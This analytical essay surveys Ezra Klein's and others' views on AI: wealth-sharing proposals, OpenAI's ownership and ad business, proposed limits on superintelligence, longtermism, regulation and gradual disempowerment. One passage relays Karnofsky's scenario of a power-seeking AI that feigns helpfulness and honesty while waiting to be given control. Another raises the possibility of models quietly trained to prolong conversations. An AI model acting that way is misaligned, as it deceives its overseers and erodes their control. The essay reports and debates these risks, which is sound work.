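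Medical advice is the most complicated case. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health every week, so many already turn to it first. But Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods. Those using the models often left out important details or missed the right answer when it appeared. Today's models are much stronger than those in the study and may ask better questions, so the gap has probably narrowed.

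Altman's broader prediction, that the price of labor would fall toward zero, is further from coming true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was removing about 16,000 American jobs a month, with young workers hit hardest. That is about 190,000 jobs a year, or roughly one in 800.

### From a tax to a "public wealth fund"

OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with a 13-page paper. Its main idea is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen. The Next Web (2026) compared the fund to Alaska's. The paper also suggests a four-day week without a pay cut, and Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes its proposals for higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income and possibly "automated labor". Gale had raised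 a problem with taxing automation in 2022, when he said of Bill Gates's proposed robot tax that he could not see how to define a robot in a way that left out washing machines.

The new plan is vaguer than the old one. In 2021 Altman named a tax, a rate and an approximate payment. In 2026 OpenAI wanted governments and AI companies to work out together where the fund's money should come from. Gardels filled that gap in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* by pointing back to Altman's 2.5%. Lichtenberg notes that the paper names no corporate tax rate either, and quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who dismissed it as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". On its page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000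 to develop them.

Other people soon suggested specific figures. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies would pay it in shares to a public fund. In July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, The Irish Times (2026) reported.

These can be compared using two figures. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and Altman uses a figure of 250 million adults in his essay.

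| Proposal | OpenAI's contribution | Per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2021 tax, 2.5% every year | $21 billion a year | $85 a year |
| OpenAI's 2026 offer, 5% once | $43 billion | $170 |
| Sanders's tax, 50% once | $426 billion | $1,700 |

OpenAI's offer is worth two years of the tax that Altman once wanted to make permanent. Even Sanders's tax would not give each adult much from this one company. Altman's $13,500 depended on taxing the whole economy, including land, and a fund that holds only AI companies would need them to become many times more valuable to pay that much. The fund would also lose money if their shares fell. Fortune (2026) raised this problem in July, along with several others, including who would choose the investments.

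The answer to Klein's question so far is that some of the winners will offer a little, under political pressure and on terms they help to write. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wants to tax capital gains like wages and use the money to abolish federal income tax for people earning under $100,000. But he fiercely opposed California's proposal for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. Lichtenberg reports estimates that more than $1 trillion of billionaires' wealth left the state in anticipation of the tax, which is the avoidance Gale warned about. But leaving California is much easier than leaving the American market, so a federal tax based on American sales should be harder to avoid.

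### Who owns OpenAI, and who pays it

OpenAI's structure in 2021 was itself a way of sharing wealth. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the first investors could earn at most a hundred times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a public mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. New investment has since changed those percentages.

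The foundation is very rich on paper, but no law requires it to give away a minimum share of its wealth each year. It has pledged at least $1 billion over the coming year, less than a twentieth of what the tax Altman proposed in 2021 would take from OpenAI.

OpenAI's business model has also changed. When Klein asked about its dangers, the company was mostly selling developers access to GPT-3. It now has a huge consumer business, which experts consulted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* saw as a possible advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI also began selling advertising in 2026, and MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicted that the planned stock market listing would add to the pressure to make money from ads.

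Advertisers pay for attention or sales, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep people talking and steer them toward products, while subscribers pay the same whether or not a conversation ends in a purchase. When OpenAI announced the ads, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It could keep that promise and still train a model to make conversations longer, which users would find hard to detect. Klein's concern about business models now seems more practical than his question about trillionaires, because the business model affects what hundreds of millions of people read every week.

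### Limits on superintelligence

In 2021 Altman called the AI revolution "unstoppable", which left politics to decide only who would get the money. On November 30, 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a different position, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The forum member who had complained about "or something" wanted Altman to care how people build their successors. Altman now goes further and doubts that building them well would be enough.

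Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before exceeding each one. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

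An advantage of perplexity is that a company can calculate it before anyone uses the model. But it depends on which text the company chooses, and it is a poor guide to what a model can do after further training or with tools such as a web browser. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they break into computers.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies actually have to prove their safeguards first. But the strictness of a movable limit depends on who decides when to move it, and a voluntary agreement leaves that decision to companies that earn more by going further.

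## Extreme risk, and how Klein's view moved after ChatGPT

Effective altruists had worried about humanity losing control of its future long before Altman and Brockman wrote about it in 2026. Two effective altruists, Karnofsky and the philosopher William MacAskill, came on the show before ChatGPT was released.

### Karnofsky's most important century

By the time he talked with Klein in October 2021, Karnofsky had gone from evaluating charities to helping run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was betting a lot of money on the idea that this could be the most important century in history. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview from that year, he said it was driving him crazy that nobody had set out the whole argument in one place, where a skeptic could attack it. He wrote his "Most Important Century" essays to do that. The argument has three steps:

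1. Technology could eventually produce a stable civilization that spans the galaxy. Its members might be digital people, meaning computer simulations that behave exactly as a person would. Even if this takes 100,000 years, people alive now are among the earliest intelligent life in the galaxy.
2. It could happen much sooner. For most of history growth sped up, because more people had more ideas and the ideas fed more people. That loop weakened when richer families had fewer children. Software that could do everything a scientist does would restart it, because copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. Then 100,000 years of progress might take ten years, or one.
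3. AI could provide such software this century. Karnofsky put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

One way to estimate the dates was to compare computers with brains. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation a human brain does, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a program on that scale. Karnofsky admitted these methods were far from perfect. But brains are small, take few resources to make and can learn science within a lifetime, and he saw no reason people couldn't build something that does the same.

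Karnofsky answered the usual objection, that all this is too wild to be true, by arguing that every other view of the future is wild too. At 2% growth a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, a number larger than the count of atoms in the galaxy. Growth therefore has to slow at some point, and if it never speeds up first, people today are living through the fastest growth there will ever be.

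This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the argument because it sounds strange, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do science. Someone could agree that the last two centuries were extraordinary and still expect AI to need another five hundred years to get there. So the argument depends heavily on its dates, which were its weakest part in 2021. They look much more reasonable now that METR has found AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

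How much is at stake also depends on whether digital people would have experiences. Karnofsky borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that sends exactly the same signals. The patient notices nothing, and the surgeon goes on to replace all the other neurons one by one. Karnofsky concluded that consciousness probably depends on what a brain computes rather than what it is made of. But a patient whose experiences had faded would still say that nothing had changed, so the experiment cannot settle the question, and Karnofsky called his conclusion only "the better bet".

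He also doubted that AI would take over low-paid jobs first and well-paid ones last, an order he called "a really polite way for AI to develop".

### Longtermism in three sentences

MacAskill's case for longtermism rests on three sentences, which Klein quoted in the notes to The New York Times' *Three Sentences That Could Change the World — and Your Life*. The first, "Future people count", means that suffering matters just as much if the person will be born in five hundred years. For the second, "There could be a lot of them", the notes mention both tens of trillions of future people and a ratio of about a million to one. These figures are inconsistent, since even 80 trillion would be only 10,000 times the eight billion people alive now. Even the smaller ratio would make most political arguments look minor if the third sentence, "we can make their lives better", is also true.

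The last sentence is the hardest to defend, and Klein's complaint about "mathematical blackmail" applies to it. If 80 trillion people will live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves an expected 80,000 lives, but nobody can tell whether a project has lowered it by that much or not at all.

Longtermists usually reply that the risks they work on are not tiny. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, one of the books recommended in the notes, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. A program to prevent engineered pandemics would therefore be worth its cost without any calculation about trillions of people. That seems right, but a government that cared only about living citizens would also have reason to pay for the program, so longtermism adds less than it first appears to.

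As a second reply, MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and that a fairly small group of campaigners changed moral beliefs for centuries. But the campaigners were trying to free people alive at the time, so their success shows that good effects can last, not that anyone can plan them centuries ahead. MacAskill thinks AI may be an exception, because whoever controls a very powerful system could use it to make their values permanent.

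### The winter of ChatGPT

On 23 December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT and three days after repeating Christian's interview, the show repeated Altman's under a new headline. Klein wrote in the notes to The New York Times' *Who Wins — and Who Loses — in the A.I. Revolution?* (2022) that developments since the interview had "only increased the salience" of Altman's questions. ChatGPT let millions of people see a machine do a passable version of office work, which made it harder to put off asking who would get the money, though it could not show whether Altman was right about house prices.

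Klein was not yet convinced. In the notes to a listener-questions episode, The New York Times' *What I'm Thinking About at the End of 2022* (2022), he called ChatGPT "simultaneously overhyped and deeply unnerving". The following January, in The New York Times' *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution*, he interviewed Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has founded AI companies and criticizes the way most of the field builds its systems. Klein explained in the episode notes that he wanted to give skepticism a hearing amid the hype. Marcus complained that such systems could not check whether what they wrote was true, so anyone could use them to produce huge quantities of misinformation.

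Klein agreed with much of this. He later described asking a chatbot to write a college application essay about a childhood car accident. It wrote an excellent one, in which he took up martial arts and worked with other crash survivors in a hospital, but none of it had happened.

In his March 2023 column "This Changes Everything", Klein argued that people would have to adapt to AI much faster or make an enforceable decision to slow it down. He added that even doing both might not be enough.

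### The forgotten middle

Klein returned to 80,000 Hours in July 2023 to talk about regulation. He thought competition governed AI development, both among Microsoft, Google, Meta and a few others for customers and between the United States and China. Anyone who suggested slowing down would hear that a rival was about to get ahead, and Klein thought this argument prevailed over almost any worry about safety.

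The race also affected what companies chose to build. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had solved a fundamental scientific problem, but as far as Klein knew, nobody had paid DeepMind for it. Chatbots got more attention because they had a clear path to profit. He suggested that governments offer prizes, perhaps a billion dollars for an AI that solves a named problem in science or medicine. He would also have banned companies from making money by using AI to manipulate consumers, since a chatbot that had talked with somebody for years would be very good at manipulating them.

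Klein thought that neither AI ethics researchers, who studied bias and misinformation, nor people worried about existential risk, who studied extinction, spent enough time on how companies would make money from AI and how competition would change the technology. He called this subject a "weird forgotten middle". One of his examples was a trading fund that connects a system it barely understands to the markets and tells it to earn as much as possible. The example combines Christian's concern about badly specified targets with Chiang's concern about financial motives, since the fund has a strong financial reason not to look too closely at the system.

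Klein thought effective altruists had missed this because capitalism was a blind spot for them. He said the movement was uncomfortable criticizing business models and wealthy people. Wiblin replied that many people were already saying capitalism might destroy the world through this race. Klein agreed that they now saw the race, though he said this had happened "all of a sudden", and he still thought they neglected the rest.

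Klein advised against asking for a slowdown when seeking regulation. He thought a demand like "You need to achieve X before you can release a product" could win, and would slow companies down anyway. For instance, Congress might require developers to explain how their systems reach their answers, which none of them could do. It could also make them liable for harm they should have foreseen. A microwave's maker is responsible if it explodes when a four-year-old hits all the buttons, but not if somebody uses it as a club. Klein was less hopeful about independent audits because he had talked to some of the auditors and doubted that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. A passed audit might therefore reassure people for no good reason.

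All of this assumed there would be time. "Policy is a lagging field," Klein said, and does not stay ahead of exponential progress. Governments could hire several hundred experts and learn as they went if AI improved at a moderate pace, but they could do little except hope if it improved explosively. He thought the moderate pace was more likely. He still had "a fair amount of scepticism" that AGI would arrive soon, and was waiting to see whether the next generation of models would be a big jump.

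Klein was also puzzled by his friends in AI safety. Some believed AI might kill everyone but couldn't name the members of Congress working on the issue, and a surprising number had jobs at the companies building AI. He suspected they simply found the work exciting.

Karnofsky offered a different explanation after he joined Anthropic in 2025. He told Wiblin that July that humanity was handling AI about as badly as it could, close to 0 on a scale of 10. But he did not think every company wanted to slow down and was only waiting for the others. He thought many of Anthropic's competitors did not believe in the risks and would be delighted if it dropped out. He thought it was better to stay at the front, find safety measures that put little burden on a company, and get rivals to copy them. Open Philanthropy had seen this approach work when campaigners persuaded food companies one by one to promise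 cage-free eggs.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, as he acknowledged. His argument also depends on what the other companies want, which can change. OpenAI's call for shared limits in November 2026 suggests that at least one big rival might slow down if others did, which would strengthen the case for an agreement rather than staying in the race. Karnofsky himself said the risk could not become low without government rules that apply to everyone.

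### A slower kind of catastrophe

By 2025 Klein was treating AGI as something governments should prepare for. In March the show ran *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. According to The New York Times' notes to the episode, Buchanan believed that AGI, "or something like AGI", was just over the horizon.

That week Klein also recorded *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen thought the government should prepare for AI by laying people off, but Klein first wanted to know what the AI would be used for. He expected AI to produce many more promising drugs within five to ten years, and regulators would then need more test animals, more volunteers and perhaps more staff. Cowen imagined a foreign aid agency of 350 people plus AGI. Klein could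 imagine one too, but he said AGI hardly mattered in the example. People would still have to give the vaccinations, and a government that knew what it wanted from foreign aid could reform the agency without waiting for AI.

Klein went further in December 2025 in *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I*, an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*. He said that AI was already fundamentally changing society, and that he could no longer believe it was a modest technology or that progress would stop here. He took the risk of human extinction seriously, but he did not believe a system would improve itself beyond human control overnight, because the world has too much friction. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 took months, so it does not contradict his view.

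Klein also thought that talking about extinction was a poor way to reduce the risk, because people who use a chatbot for homework or for help tidying a desk, as he had just done, find it hard to believe that AI will kill them. This is a point about persuasion, since a harmless product today is weak evidence about whether a much stronger one will be safe.

Klein feared that people would hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until in a few decades they no longer understood the systems running large parts of society. Karnofsky had told Wiblin about a similar risk, saying that an AI that wanted power would do best to be helpful and honest and wait, because people would put it in charge of more and more. In Klein's version, the AI needs no plan. The two scenarios would look the same for years, which makes it hard to know whether a system's good behavior is reassuring.

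On the same podcast, Klein said that the alignment problem was "first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations". This stretches the term, which Christian uses for the problem of a system not doing what its makers want. Klein was talking about makers who want the wrong things. An honest, public-spirited developer would still have to solve the first problem, and solving it would not fix the second.

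The remark continues his old concern with business models. He has also kept the interest in public investment that motivated his 2021 proposal on meat substitutes. He and Hayes discussed how to get the most public benefit from AI in *AI and the Public Good with Ezra Klein*, a conversation released by All In with Chris Hayes on 20 May 2026.

Klein has changed his mind more about the scale of the danger. In 2021 he thought existential risk got too much coverage compared with the next twenty years, and his own worries were mostly about jobs and inequality. On 9 October 2026 he interviewed the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The episode's notes, in The New York Times' *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), include the question of whether AI is an "alien mind" or something more normal. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's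 *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect it to transform society but reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

Nine days later Klein published a column that leaned the other way, described in *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026). Klein asked readers to imagine a button that would bring cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery in exchange for living in a world they barely understood and no longer controlled. He was inclined not to press it. His father is a mathematician, and OpenAI's systems had solved the central problems of his father's field in an afternoon. Klein wrote that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". Altman's payments would not help with that inferiority, since the people in Klein's example are already rich.

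Klein called the danger "gradual disempowerment", a term from *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served people largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI takes over those roles, the need disappears, and companies that have grown rich from AI can use their money to influence the laws and opinions that might have restrained them. This could happen without any AI rebelling, but they still count it as an existential catastrophe because people might never regain their influence. Klein has therefore ended up worrying about an existential risk, though a much slower one than the kind he complained about in 2021.

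Fondacaro thinks Klein sees the issue as someone at the top would, because most people have never understood the forces that shape their lives. They control MRI machines through licensing, liability and professional standards, without knowing any physics. Fondacaro also points to a study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, whose decisions improved after AI learned to beat them. That example is less comforting for mathematicians and managers, who aren't protected by a rule like the one that makes Go players choose their own moves in tournaments.

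The point about institutions is stronger, and it is true that few people could ever follow the mathematics. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about those same institutions. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can keep its licensing boards and courts and still have less reason to listen to the people who use them. Fondacaro also accuses Klein of ignoring markets, which is hard to reconcile with what Klein said on *The Last Invention*.
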